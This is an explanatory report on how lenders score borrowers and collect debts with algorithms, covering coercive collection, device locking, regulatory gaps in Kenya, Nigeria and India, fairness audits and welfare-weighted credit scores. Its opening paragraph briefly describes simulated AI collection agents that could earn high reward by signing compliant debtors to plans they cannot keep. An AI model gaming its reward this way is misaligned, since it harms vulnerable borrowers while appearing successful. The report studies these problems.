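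Researchers tested collection agents on simulated debtors. The debtors they classed as "helpless" reached an agreement 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent overall, and were more satisfied with the conversation. But their agreements scored lower on long-term sustainability, at 90.7 percent compared with 94.9 percent. An agent could earn a high reward by being kind to people who give in easily while signing them up to plans they cannot keep. The researchers count leniency as a weakness and criticise most models for conceding too much.

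Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, helped produce both of these negotiation studies. Both are simulations, so neither shows what happens when such an agent calls real borrowers.

### Calling family and colleagues

A lender can apply more pressure by telling other people about the debt. *Angry Borrowers* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies a Chinese lender that took its borrowers' most frequent contacts from their phone accounts. For the first three days after the due date, the lender warned borrowers that it would notify these contacts. On the fourth day, its agents began calling them.

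The agents had time for only about 75 percent of their cases. Liao and colleagues compared borrowers whose contacts were called late in the day with similar borrowers whose contacts were not called. Calling the contacts raised the default rate by 5.9 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The researchers conclude that some borrowers were so angry that they refused to pay.

The lender did not choose these borrowers at random, so the result depends on the two groups being as similar as they appear. Another possible explanation is that once the lender has told a borrower's family, it can no longer threaten to do so, and the borrower has less reason to pay. Liao and colleagues think anger is the better explanation because the effect was concentrated among men, who in earlier research retaliated more and cared less about privacy. The effect was also strongest before September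 2016, when few borrowers expected the calls, and was no longer statistically significant after that.

The threat itself can increase repayment, according to earlier studies that Liao and colleagues cite. A lender might therefore gain from threatening to call people's families even if it loses money on each call. It would sometimes have to make the calls to keep the threat credible.

The lender that Choi and colleagues studied offers some evidence that calling emergency contacts can work. Until April 2022, its human callers rang these contacts much more often than the machine did in the first days. The company then stopped both from calling contacts before the fifth day, and the human callers' lead over the machine through day four shrank from 13.3 to 9.4 percentage points. The researchers see this as a sign that calling contacts is effective, but the machine had also improved in the autumn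 of 2021, which could explain part of the change.

By contrast, *When Less Is More?* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used microloan collection records to train a system that chose actions over the whole life of a loan. The strategy it recommended used "harsh" actions, such as notifying a borrower's contacts, 60 percent less often and generally recovered more money. Optimising each instalment separately cut harsh actions by 49 percent but recovered less than the whole-loan strategy. For some groups of borrowers, the original harsh approach still worked better. These results are calculated from past data. If collectors had used harsh actions mainly on difficult cases, the data would make those actions look less useful than they were.

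Repayment alone cannot show whether the calls are acceptable. In the later period of the *Angry Borrowers* study, they had no clear effect on default, so a lender that looked only at repayment would have had no strong reason to stop. Yet each call revealed someone's debt to people who had no part in it. Serious harm can also be too rare to noticeably change the average repayment rate. In mid-2016, Chinese national media reported suicides among students who had taken such loans, and the authorities banned the business from college campuses that August.

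### Policy, pay and ranking

It can be wrong to blame an algorithm for what happens in collection. At the lender in *Angry Borrowers*, for example, three separate decisions led to each call.

| Decision | What the lender did | Effect on the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Chose to contact borrowers' families, friends and colleagues | Made the calls part of the job |
| Collectors' pay | Gave agents a share of what they collected, if phone records proved that they had reached a contact | Rewarded agents for making the calls |
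| Algorithm's ranking | Put the borrowers most likely to repay at the top of each agent's list | Decided whose contacts received calls first |

The algorithm mainly affected who was harmed, because agents using a different ranking would probably have called about as many families. It also directed the calls towards borrowers with a good chance of repaying, some of whom might have paid after another reminder.

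Callers' pay can have a similar effect even where the company has no policy of shaming anyone. At the lender in Choi and colleagues' study, human callers earned performance pay based on what they collected, and could keep a case for longer if the borrower promised to pay. To stop callers from inventing promises, the company fined them 300 yuan for each false one, when a typical monthly salary was about 5,000 yuan. The fine protected the accuracy of the company's records, but did not discourage callers from pressing borrowers into promises they could not afford to keep.

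An algorithm is more directly responsible if the lender lets it choose among messages, calls and contact with relatives, and it keeps using whichever recovers the most money. People at the lender still decide which actions it can choose from, but they may not know how often it uses the harshest one, or on whom.

A trial like the Dutch one could isolate the algorithm's effect. The same people called both groups, and only the method of choosing the calls differed. If the agency had also recorded complaints and asked borrowers how they had found the money, it could have measured whether the algorithm caused more or less hardship than the officers did. By contrast, the account of Valentine Amondi, the Kenyan trader, does not show whether a model, a bonus or a manager's instruction prompted the lender's agents to start calling within days.

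### Locking the device

Some lenders use a device that the borrower owns or is buying as digital collateral. They disable it remotely when a payment is late and restore it when the borrower pays. Because they don't have to repossess the device, they can lend even where collecting it would cost more than it is worth.

In *Digital Collateral* (2021), Gertler, Green and Wolfram tested this with Fenix, a Ugandan company that sells solar power systems on credit. Fenix also offers school-fee loans to customers who have paid reliably, secured by their solar systems. The researchers randomly divided customers into four groups. One was offered a loan with the lock, and another a loan without it. A third accepted a loan with the lock but then learned that Fenix would not use it. The fourth received no offer.

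The third group made it possible to separate two effects. Its members had agreed to the same terms as the first group, so any difference in repayment between those two groups came from the lock's effect on behaviour. Neither the second nor the third group had a lock on their loans, so any difference in repayment between them came from who had been willing to accept one.

Customers repaid 62 percent of what they owed on the unlocked loans and 73 percent on the locked ones. The lock raised the share who repaid in full by 19 percentage points. About two-thirds of the improvement came from changed behaviour, and the rest from riskier customers turning down the locked loan. The lender's annual rate of return rose by 38 percentage points, or by 49 in the published version of *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024).

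Households also benefited. Among families offered a loan, the share of children enrolled in school rose from 88 to 91 percent, and spending on schooling rose by 26 percent per child. The researchers found no significant effects on assets or total borrowing. The evidence is that the loan helped children stay in school and that the lock made the loan much less costly to offer. Because the school results combine families offered loans with and without the lock, they do not show that being locked out helped anyone.

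The lender's accounts also leave out what borrowers lost when their systems were locked. The median household with a locked loan went without its solar system for 50 of the first 200 days. Some families may have chosen not to pay for days when they did not need power, while others may have wanted light and been unable to afford it. In the researchers' model, a more effective lock does not necessarily raise welfare, because it destroys more value each time the lender uses it.

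Locking a borrower's phone can be especially harmful, because she may need it to earn the money she owes. In *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing*, Gertler, Green and colleagues (2024) studied a lender that financed smartphones in Mexico and locked them after one missed weekly payment. They used a pricing experiment with about 30,000 customers to estimate a model of how people choose and repay these loans. Access to the loans was worth as much to customers as a 3.4 percent rise in income over two years, while the lender earned annual returns of 143 to 201 percent. If competition had pushed its return down to 25 percent, the benefit to customers would have risen to 6 percent.

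In the model, the best contract for the safest customers allowed ten missed payments before locking the phone, and increased their gains by 10 to 15 percent. Harsher penalties, such as locking the phone for several weeks after one missed payment, did not improve on the standard contract for any group. A weaker lock, such as one that disabled only some apps, left customers worse off because it reduced their incentive to repay and so raised prices.

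The 3.4 percent figure is an upper bound, since the model assumes customers had no other way to finance a phone. It also assumes they chose rationally, so a customer who underestimated how often she would miss a payment would count as having gained from a loan she later regretted.

### India's new recovery rules

In August 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued rules on how banks and other regulated lenders may recover loans. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The table summarises the main ones, based on *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices* (Kumar, 2026).

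| Practice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Calls and visits | Generally only between 8 am and 7 pm, and at least a day's notice before an agency's first visit |
| Pressure on the borrower | No abuse, threats, anonymous calls or repeated harassment |
| Family, friends and colleagues | No intimidation or public humiliation |
| Social media | No publishing of a borrower's details, photographs or recordings to shame her |
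| Collectors' pay | Lenders must check that incentives do not encourage aggressive or unethical recovery |
| Records | Lenders must record recovery conversations and generally keep the records for at least six months |
| Outside agencies | The lender remains fully accountable for what they do |

Lenders may lock a phone, tablet or laptop only if the loan paid for that device. They can restrict some functions once the loan is 30 days overdue and fully lock the device after 60 days. Even then, incoming calls, text messages, emergency communication and functions the borrower needs for work must remain available. Lenders also cannot use the locking software to read the borrower's contacts, photographs, messages or location.

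The rules let lenders maximise the money they recover but restrict how they do it. In the earlier example of the woman who owed 1,000 shillings, a ban on calls that humiliate her in front of her contacts would cost the lender 25 shillings and prevent most of the harm. The rules also cover incentives and outside agencies as well as company policy, which makes it harder for a lender to prohibit harassment on paper while paying people to carry it out.

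The limits on locking involve a harder trade-off. Under them, a borrower who has paid off her phone will not be able to use it as security for a cash loan, so some people with nothing else to offer may lose access to credit. PayJoy, a company that finances phones in Mexico and elsewhere, makes such loans, and the Ugandan school-fee loans worked similarly with solar systems. But locking a phone can cut off someone's income, which is much less likely with a solar lamp.

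For loans on the device itself, a 60-day wait is close to the ten missed weekly payments that suited the safest Mexican customers. It may suit riskier borrowers less, because a more lenient lender has to charge more to cover its losses. Based on the Mexican results, keeping some functions available could also raise prices, though the model did not cover this combination of rules.

### How coerced repayment becomes a good label

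A repayment label doesn't record what the lender did to get the money. If a borrower pays after an agent calls her employer, the lender's next scoring model may learn only that someone like her repaid.

The lender from the earlier examples charges 150 shillings on a loan of 1,000 and breaks even if about 87 percent of borrowers repay. Suppose it lends to 1,000 people who regularly phone many friends and relatives. With ordinary reminders, 820 of them would repay. If agents also call the families of the other 180, 80 of them would pay too, perhaps with a relative's money.

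| | Reminders only | Calls to families as well |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 820 | 900 |
| Defaulted | 180 | 100 |
| Repayment probability the model learns | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Lender's profit before collection costs | −57,000 | +35,000 |
| Decision on similar applicants | Refuse | Approve |

The model now treats a wide circle of contacts as a sign of reliability, but it partly measures how many people the lender can contact to embarrass the borrower. If the lender counts their payments as on time, the 80 borrowers who paid under pressure may also qualify for larger loans and owe more the next time they run into trouble.

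Parts of this chain are documented. The lender in Choi and colleagues' study updated late borrowers' internal credit scores every day, using the outcomes of the previous day's calls. But no study has traced a coerced repayment through to a later approval, so the rest is an inference from how lenders train their models. The opposite error is also possible. If calls to relatives make some borrowers angry enough to default, as Liao and colleagues argue, the model will learn to refuse people who would have paid a more considerate lender.

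A model trained on coerced repayments can also overestimate repayment when the rules change. If the lender has to stop calling borrowers' families, its model will still predict that 90 percent of similar applicants will repay, but only 82 percent will. The lender could avoid this by recording which actions came before each payment, then training its approval model only on what borrowers did before collectors escalated.

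That model would turn the whole group down, including the 820 who needed no pressure. To keep lending to them without the calls, the lender would have to raise its fee from 150 to about 220 shillings. Those 820 borrowers would together pay about 57,000 shillings more to spare the 180 others and their families. This is about 317 shillings for each late borrower, assuming that the higher fee does not cause more defaults. If calls to a late borrower's contacts do 390 shillings of harm, as in the first example, the higher fee is better for borrowers as a group, although the calls would look better in the lender's repayment records.

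## Why the checks in place did not catch the harm

In the last example, the lender's model learned to predict a repayment rate of 90 percent, partly because agents had called borrowers' families. An analyst testing that model would find that its prediction matched the actual rate and approve it, because the test would not show that agents had made those calls.

Regulators, app stores and credit bureaus also act as outside checks on lenders. The experiments found no average harm from access to loans, so it would be unfair to say these checks missed one. But there is good evidence of undisclosed fees, harassment, misuse of personal data and debts that some borrowers could not pay off.

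Such harms can continue because nobody examines the lender, because an examiner measures the wrong quantity, or because someone finds the problem but has no power to act on it. These failures need different remedies. For example, stronger powers don't help a regulator that looks only at default rates.

### What each check measures

| Check | Who runs it | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
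| Model validation | The lender or the model's developer | How well the score predicts repayment | How borrowers found the money |
| Portfolio default rate | The lender and its investors | The share of loans or money unpaid | Late fees, and payments made under pressure |
| Credit-bureau data | Bureaus, using lenders' reports | Reported debts and defaults | Loans from lenders that do not report |
| Privacy review | The lender or a data-protection authority | Consent, and lawful use of data | Whether the loan was affordable |
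| App-store review | The store's owner | The app's stated terms and its access to the phone | What the lender charges and does after paying out |
| Fairness audit | The lender or an outside monitor | Differences between groups in approvals and prices | Harm that falls equally on every group |
| Complaints | Lenders and regulators | Problems that people notice and report | Charges people do not notice, and mistaken refusals |
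| Central-bank supervision | The central bank | The soundness of banks, and the fitness of licensed lenders | Lenders outside its powers |

None of these checks routinely compares borrowers with similar people who did not get a loan, so none measures the welfare effect.

### Tests of the wrong quantity

Developers often test their own models. Mwesigwa and colleagues attended the launch of a credit score built by Moonshot, the Nairobi start-up. The company's chief technology officer told bankers and other lenders that the score was 80 percent better than the competition at separating good borrowers from bad. Moonshot had compared it with three industry-standard scores but did not name them, so the audience could not check the claim. Even if true, the claim was only about predicting repayment.

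Lenders notice when a model predicts repayment badly, because they lose money. Bank staff complained to Mwesigwa and colleagues about scorecards with high Gini coefficients and high default rates, a real problem that they suspected came from poor data. When a model predicts repayment well but harms borrowers, lenders get no such warning.

The default rate can also look acceptable while a lender misleads its customers. Borrowers eventually repaid 85 percent of Kutchova loans in full, despite the undisclosed late fees. A regulator could have found those fees by comparing a few hundred loan records with the published terms, which requires no model of repayment.

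A credit bureau can show that a borrower owes money to five lenders only if all five report to it. In 2020, Kenya banned unregulated lenders from reporting to credit bureaus. This protected borrowers from negative listings by those lenders, but it also kept later defaults on the lenders' loans out of the bureaus' records.

Sharing data more widely has proved difficult. At a Nairobi workshop in 2025, which the moderator described as the first of its kind since 2018, representatives of banks and phone companies refused to share what they called their own data, arguing that they had spent heavily to acquire it. Each lender therefore still sees only part of what many customers owe.

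Kenya has had a data-protection law since 2019 and a commissioner who receives complaints. Privacy rules can prevent some of the harm in debt collection, since a lender that never obtains a borrower's contacts cannot call them. But firms can treat consent as a formality. A bank's product lead told Mwesigwa and colleagues that an app needs "the right permissioning" before it can "snoop" on a phone's messages. The researchers concluded that firms used data well beyond the purposes they had collected it for.

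Even a lender with proper consent for every message it reads can make a loan that leaves the borrower short of food. Strict privacy rules can also make some debt problems harder to detect, since a lender whose app cannot read M-Pesa messages will not see that a customer borrowed elsewhere to repay the loan.

### Kenya: seven years without a supervisor

Kenya's central bank supervised the bank behind M-Shwari from the start, but it had no power to license app lenders that took no deposits. Tala, one of these lenders, entered the market in 2014, but Parliament did not change the law until December 2021. Regulations followed in March 2022.

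Of the checks in place, only complaints worked, and they worked slowly. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) attributes the licensing system to public concern about high costs, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information. People had identified the main problems, but for years no financial regulator had the power to shut down an app lender that caused them.

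The new law did not bring every lender under supervision at once. Lenders had six months to apply for a licence, and 288 did. According to Central Banking's *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to ‘cease and desist’*, the Central Bank of Kenya had approved ten applications when it ordered non-applicants to stop operating. The other 278 were still pending.

By 14 July 2026 the bank had received more than 800 applications and issued 252 licences, fewer than one for every three applications. It says most of the remaining applicants still have to submit documents. The number of licences was up from 227 in April, according to HapaKenya's *List of CBK licensed digital loan companies in Kenya April 2026* (2026).

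Parliament widened the central bank's powers again in December 2024 to cover other businesses that lend without taking deposits, such as firms that sell goods on credit. The bank was still reworking the detailed rules when Mwesigwa and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2025.

The bank can revoke the licence of a lender that mistreats customers. It says its reviews of applicants have focused on business models, consumer protection, and whether owners and managers are fit to run a lender. It does not mention testing credit models. The reviews can keep out some dishonest firms, but a respectable owner with a sound business plan can still use a credit model that favours people who repay by going hungry.

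The figures it published in July 2026 also measure the amount of lending. Licensed lenders had made 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings by May, but the announcement gives no figures for late fees, repeat borrowing or complaints. Borrowers can look up a lender in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), which gives each lender's contact details and licence date. This helps them avoid unlicensed lenders but does not help them choose between licensed ones.

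Supervision of lenders also does not cover some of the firms that build the models. Moonshot sells its scores to regulated and unregulated lenders. If one of its scores had a fault, the central bank might find the fault at a licensed lender while an unregulated lender kept using the same score.

### Nigeria: rules that a court suspended

Nigeria's consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), took charge of loan apps, beginning with an interim registration system in 2022 after it received many complaints. In August 2022, the FCCPC told Google to remove certain loan apps and told technology companies to stop serving lenders that were under investigation or lacked its approval, according to Templars' *The FCCPC Guidelines on Digital Lending* (2022).

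Afriwise's *Key Highlights of the Digital Electronic Online or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations* reports that fuller regulations took effect on 21 July 2025. They also cover airtime loans and "buy now, pay later" credit. Templars notes that they place extra duties on platforms that host loan apps. Lenders must disclose all charges before a customer accepts a loan, and may not lend to people who have not asked for a loan. The maximum fine is 100 million naira or 1 percent of turnover.

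Registered lenders numbered 521 by early January 2026, according to Nairametrics' *FCCPC begins enforcement on unregistered loan apps, revokes conditional approvals* (2026). Adewale Adeoye, a financial analyst in Lagos, told Nairametrics that enforcement could be difficult with so many lenders, because the FCCPC also protects consumers in every other part of the economy.

That month the commission began removing lenders that had missed the deadline from its register. But in April a court suspended the regulations while it heard a challenge from WASPAN, an association of companies that provide services over mobile networks. The commission stopped enforcing the regulations and issued no new approvals under them. Nairametrics' *FCCPC denies approving 48 loan apps, rejects 505 lenders claim* (2026) describes how in June the commission denied a report that it had approved another 48 apps.

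The court upheld the regulations on 20 July 2026, and the commission resumed enforcement (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). Within two days, WASPAN had appealed and asked for another injunction (Agbo, *WASPAN challenges FCCPC’s digital lending powers at Court of Appeal*, 2026). For about three months, Nigeria had detailed rules that its regulator was willing to enforce but could not.

The regulations also require lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, but whether this protects borrowers depends largely on how lenders do it. Suppose a woman earns 60,000 naira a month, spends 55,000 on rent and food, and applies for a loan that will cost 12,000 to repay next month. Her budget shows that she can spare only 5,000. A repayment score might still give her a 95 percent chance of repaying, because people like her usually cut back on food and pay. The rule will not protect her if the regulator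 accepts that score as evidence that she can repay. But if the regulator insists on a budget, she will be refused, even if she needs the loan for something more urgent than next month's food.

*Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending* (Usim, 2026) reports that lenders have become more selective, and that people with poor repayment records or unstable incomes may find it harder to borrow. This will spare some of them a debt they could not manage and deny others a loan that would have helped. The commission's register lists lenders but not the people they refuse, so it cannot show how many people are in each group.

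### India: a public list and an app store

In May 2025 the Reserve Bank of India issued directions requiring the banks and finance companies it regulates to report every digital lending app that they or their partners use. The Reserve Bank has published the list since July 2025 but does not verify what lenders report. The directions also prohibit these apps from reading a phone's contacts, call logs and files. Google had already barred personal-loan apps from reading users' contacts and photographs in 2023.

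Apps accused of this conduct were still in Google's store in August 2026. On 7 August the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a government agency, ordered Google to take down six loan apps. On 19 August it ordered Google to remove three more within three hours. These were Horizon Cash Service, Money Score Monitor and Zelicredit. Free Press Journal's *I4C Orders Google To Remove 3 Malicious Loan Apps Over Data Theft* reports that all nine allegedly advertised low interest rates, then charged far more and collected sensitive data. The agency said the latest three had access to borrowers' contacts, photographs and cameras, and that advertisements on Google Play had promoted them.

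The public list probably did little to stop them because it includes only apps that regulated lenders have claimed as their own. An app run by anyone else is missing from it, but a borrower in a hurry may never check. The list would stop more of these apps if Google checked every loan app against it before publication and after each update. Even then, an operator could falsely name a regulated lender as its partner, or submit an app for some other purpose and add loans later. The orders do not establish how these nine apps came to be published.

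App-store review also comes too early to detect some of the harm. A reviewer can see the advertised interest rate and the request to read contacts, but borrowers learn the real charge only after taking the loan. Unlike Kenya's central bank before 2021, the Indian agency had the power to act, and Google complied. But removing an app from the store does not refund borrowers or recover the data the app has already copied.

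### A fairness audit of Upstart

Upstart is one of the few lenders that have let outsiders test a working credit model and publish the results. The American platform uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans, partly based on applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that using education data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this but made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an independent monitor test its model.

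The monitor, a team led by the law firm Relman Colfax, published four reports between 2021 and 2024, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). American law prohibits lenders from using race or sex in a credit model, or an input that works mainly as a stand-in for either. The team found no evidence that any single input was such a stand-in, but it warned that its method could not detect one that the model had created by combining several inputs.

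The team then compared approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 50 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.88. The team treated any ratio below 0.90 as a gap large enough to matter, and found one for Black applicants. The gap alone did not show that Upstart had broken the law, because a lender can justify a gap if the model serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory model would serve that need equally well.

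The team found a model that would have narrowed the gap and considered it a likely alternative. But Upstart updated its own model before the team finished its analysis, so the team could only recommend that Upstart use the same tests on future versions. An auditor would have the same problem at the Kenyan bank that updates its models for repeat customers every month, since an annual audit could describe a model the bank has since replaced several times.

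Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations but rejected the one that determined when it would have to switch to a fairer model. The disagreement was partly about statistics. Suppose the existing model scores 70 for accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 68 to 72, and a fairer model scores 69. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model because its score falls within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly and might find that the gap is one point, give or take half a point, which would make the fairer model slightly but measurably less accurate.

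Both calculations can be correct. The important question is whether such a small loss of accuracy affects the business. Upstart argued that it does, because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that alternatives often score a little worse on accuracy because developers tuned the original model for it. A lender that considers only models that score at least as well as the original may almost never adopt a fairer one.

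The choice of measure also affected how much accuracy a fairer model appeared to lose. Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment to estimate how much cash a loan will bring in. The team found that a fairer model predicted default alone practically as well as the existing one. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to have been in predicting early repayment, which reduces a lender's interest but is usually good for the borrower.

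This is the clearest documented case of a finding that nobody had the power to enforce. The monitor, Relman Colfax, could test the model and publish its conclusions, but the agreement did not let it impose its standard. It acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, so the outcome is partly due to unclear law. Upstart deserves credit for providing data that most lenders keep secret.

### How a model could pass and still harm borrowers

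A model could pass all of these fairness tests and still harm borrowers, because the tests compare groups. If loans leave a tenth of Black borrowers and a tenth of white borrowers unable to pay their rent, the tests will show no gap between the two groups.

A lender could improve its adverse impact ratio by making harmful loans. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the lender approves 500 of the white applicants and 400 of the Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.80. If the lender approves another 60 Black applicants, the ratio rises to 0.92 and the lender passes. The ratio is 0.92 whether each of those 60 loans leaves the borrower $100 worse off, for a total loss of $6,000, or $100 better off, for a total gain of $6,000.

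The Upstart reports contain no evidence that the company's loans harm people. The team estimated how switching to a fairer model would affect consumers, with mixed results. But that analysis compared one model with another, so it could not show whether the loans helped consumers.

Fairness audits can still detect a different harm, which is a lender turning away a group more often than it needs to. The creditworthy women in the earlier example who used their phones very little are one such case. To find the problem, an audit of that lender would have to include the light users it refused and record their gender.

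### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Their developers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test accuracy. Lenders must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring among the systems that the new date covers.

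The Act will require much more documentation than most of the checks described so far, but it may not stop developers from measuring the wrong quantity. Developers have to show that a system performs well for its intended purpose, and they define that purpose themselves. If the purpose is to predict repayment, a model performs well when it accurately selects people who will repay, even if they will go hungry to do so. In most cases, developers of credit scores will also assess their own compliance.

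Because severe debt can damage someone's health, a regulator could use the Act's duty to manage risks to ask a lender what it knows about hardship among borrowers who repay. But the Act does not require lenders to measure how their loans affect borrowers' welfare.

These duties may not apply to two parts of the lending process. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk credit category, so a lender could use an exempt fraud score to refuse someone who shares a phone. A model used only to choose which late borrowers to call probably falls outside the category too, because it does not assess whether someone should get credit. Most of the African lenders discussed here do not operate in Europe, so the Act would affect them only if their own governments adopted similar rules.

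### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who wanted to know whether a lender's models harm borrowers would need four kinds of data that the usual checks leave out.

| Data | What it could show | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after repayment | Whether borrowers gave up food, rent or stock to pay | Surveys of borrowers |
| Borrowing elsewhere | Whether one loan paid off another | Other lenders, credit bureaus and mobile-money records |
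| Refused applicants | Who was wrongly turned away, and how they managed without the loan | Application records, surveys and random approval |
| Contact logs | Whom collectors called, how often, and what they said | The lender and its collection agencies |

The auditor would have to collect the outcomes directly. A survey of 400 borrowers chosen at random from those who repaid could estimate the share who had cut back on food to within about 5 percentage points. That would be enough to identify a lender whose customers are struggling, but not to show that the loans caused the hardship. For that, the auditor would need a comparison group, such as applicants who scored just below the lender's cutoff.

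Detecting harm to a minority requires a larger survey. The depression trial described earlier would take about 7,600 interviews, or fewer than one for every 1,000 loans that Kenya's licensed lenders have made. The central bank could run one such study across several lenders instead of asking each small lender to pay for its own.

The auditor would trace borrowing from other lenders by matching their records on national identity numbers, since phone numbers change hands. Licensed lenders' records would still miss loans from unlicensed ones. Safaricom's payment records could fill some of that gap, because they show payments to and from a lender whether or not it has a licence. They would also reveal much about people's private lives, so the auditor would need to use them under strict controls and publish only totals. Relman Colfax and the parties to the Upstart agreement recommend a similar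 arrangement, giving researchers restricted access to lending data.

The lender would have to keep each refused application, along with the score, the reason for refusal and the model version used. These records would show whether refusals fall mainly on certain groups. To learn who would have repaid, and whether the safest customers are better off for borrowing, the auditor would also need the lender to approve some applicants at random and refuse or delay others.

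Contact logs are most useful when the auditor can link them to payments. In the example at the start of this section, a log would show that about 9 percent of repaid loans followed a call to the borrower's family. But lenders can delete logs before anyone examines them. India requires lenders to keep such records for only six months, so an auditor who visited once a year might find half of them gone.

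A regulator could make access to all four kinds of data a condition of a lender's licence. Upstart's monitor needed the company's agreement to get data or have the model changed. A central bank would not need that agreement, and if it found a problem in the records, it could require a lender to stop calling relatives or to refund an undisclosed fee.

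## Scores that count the borrower's welfare

An audit finds harm after the loans have gone out. A lender could also try to prevent harm by changing its model's objective. A welfare-sensitive score combines a loan's predicted effect on the borrower with the lender's expected profit.

### Weighing profit against welfare

Rolf and colleagues set out the basic method. The lender estimates two numbers for each applicant: p, its expected profit from the loan, and w, the loan's effect on her welfare. It also chooses a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and approves her if

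(1 − α) × p + α × w ≥ 0.

The score counts only profit when α is 0 and only welfare when α is 1. The three invented applicants from earlier illustrate the values in between. The lender expects to make 92.5 shillings on A, who would be 40 shillings worse off, and 12 on B, who would gain 20. It expects to lose 22.5 on C, who would gain 200.

| α | Approved | Lender's expected profit | Total welfare effect |
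|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | A and B | 104.5 | −20 |
| 0.10 to 0.70 | A, B and C | 82 | +180 |
| Above 0.70 | B and C | −10.5 | +220 |

C gets her loan once α exceeds 22.5 ÷ 222.5, or about 0.10. A is refused only once α exceeds 92.5 ÷ 132.5, or about 0.70.

The lender will give up α ÷ (1 − α) shillings of profit for each shilling of welfare, which is about 0.11 shillings when α is 0.10 and 2.3 when α is 0.70. When α is 0.5, profit and welfare count equally, and the lender still approves A because it gains more than she loses. Someone who thinks a shilling matters more to a poor borrower than to a lender would want a higher α.

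Each row of the table shows a trade-off where no other choice of applicants would raise both profit and welfare. Economists call the full set of such trade-offs a Pareto frontier. Rolf and colleagues prove that the rule traces this frontier when the lender knows p and w exactly, and that each additional unit of profit given up adds less welfare. The first units add the most because some applicants just below the profit cutoff would gain a good deal from a loan and cost the lender almost nothing.

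The researchers illustrated this with 39,817 YouTube videos. They used popularity as the profit score and based the quality score on a prediction of how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy that maximised engagement, giving up 0.1 percent of engagement raised average predicted quality by 1.1 percent. Much further along the frontier, gaining another 0.3 percent in quality required a 5.2 percent loss of engagement.

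### When the welfare score is wrong

A real lender has to predict w. The rule still makes the best use of the predictions if they are well calibrated, which means that applicants with a predicted gain of 50 shillings do gain 50 on average. Even if they are not, Rolf and colleagues show that the weighted total of profit and welfare falls short of the ideal, per applicant, by at most

(1 − α) × average error in p + α × average error in w.

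Suppose α is 0.5, the profit predictions are off by 10 shillings on average and the welfare predictions by 150. The shortfall could be as much as 80 shillings per applicant. With perfect predictions, the weighted total for A, B and C would be only about 44 shillings per applicant, so the guarantee would be useless. If the welfare predictions were off by 20 shillings on average, the shortfall would be at most 15.

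A welfare score can do harm if it is too inaccurate. In another test, Rolf and colleagues predicted which abalone, a kind of shellfish, were profitable to catch and which were old enough to catch sustainably. Models trained on 33 animals gave a useful trade-off between profit and sustainability. When the models were trained on only 16, giving any weight to the sustainability score made the catch less sustainable than ignoring it.

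A lender would need far more data than this. Researchers can look up an abalone's age, but nobody can observe how the same borrower would have fared both with and without a loan. The simulations also show that errors in the welfare score do more damage when the people who would gain most are the least profitable, as C is.

### The Nigerian test

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* applies the method to the 1,618 people surveyed in the Nigerian trial of random loan approval. It measures profit as what a customer repaid minus what she borrowed, and welfare by the trial's index of depression and life satisfaction.

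The researchers estimated both scores with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts customers into groups with similar credit scores. The profit forest predicts the average profit in a group. The welfare forest compares the well-being of people in the group who were approved with that of people who were not, and treats the difference as the effect of the loan.

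Each forest had 1,000 trees. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, the researchers used some customers to form the groups and others to estimate the results. They also predicted each customer's outcome only from trees that had not used her data.

Predicted profit rose with the credit score, but the clearest welfare gains were among people with low scores. Average predicted welfare was negative at the profit-maximising end of the frontier. Giving up 0.1 percent of profit raised average predicted welfare by 11 percent, and giving up 1 percent raised it by about 61 percent. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the lender's profit by 27 percent and increased welfare by almost 300 percent.

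### What an 11 percent gain means

These percentages are hard to interpret because welfare starts below zero. If the starting value were −0.10, an 11 percent improvement would bring it to −0.089 and a 61 percent improvement to −0.039. Borrowers would still be worse off on average in both cases. The paper does not state the starting value, so readers can't convert the percentages into an amount of well-being.

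The negative starting point may not mean that borrowers were harmed. The paper's graph of predicted welfare effects runs from −0.4 to 0.4, but its graphs of the trade-off run from −4 to 4, so the researchers seem to have rescaled the predictions. If they used the usual method of measuring each prediction relative to the average, a negative number would mean a smaller gain than average. The profit-maximising policy might then leave borrowers better off, though by less than other policies would.

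The trial also provides little evidence about the lender's safest customers, because people above the cutoff got approval in both groups. Björkegren and colleagues found that automatic approval raised these customers' borrowing by only 1,227 naira (about $3), which was not statistically significant. Any estimate that loans harm them therefore comes mostly from the model, not the experiment.

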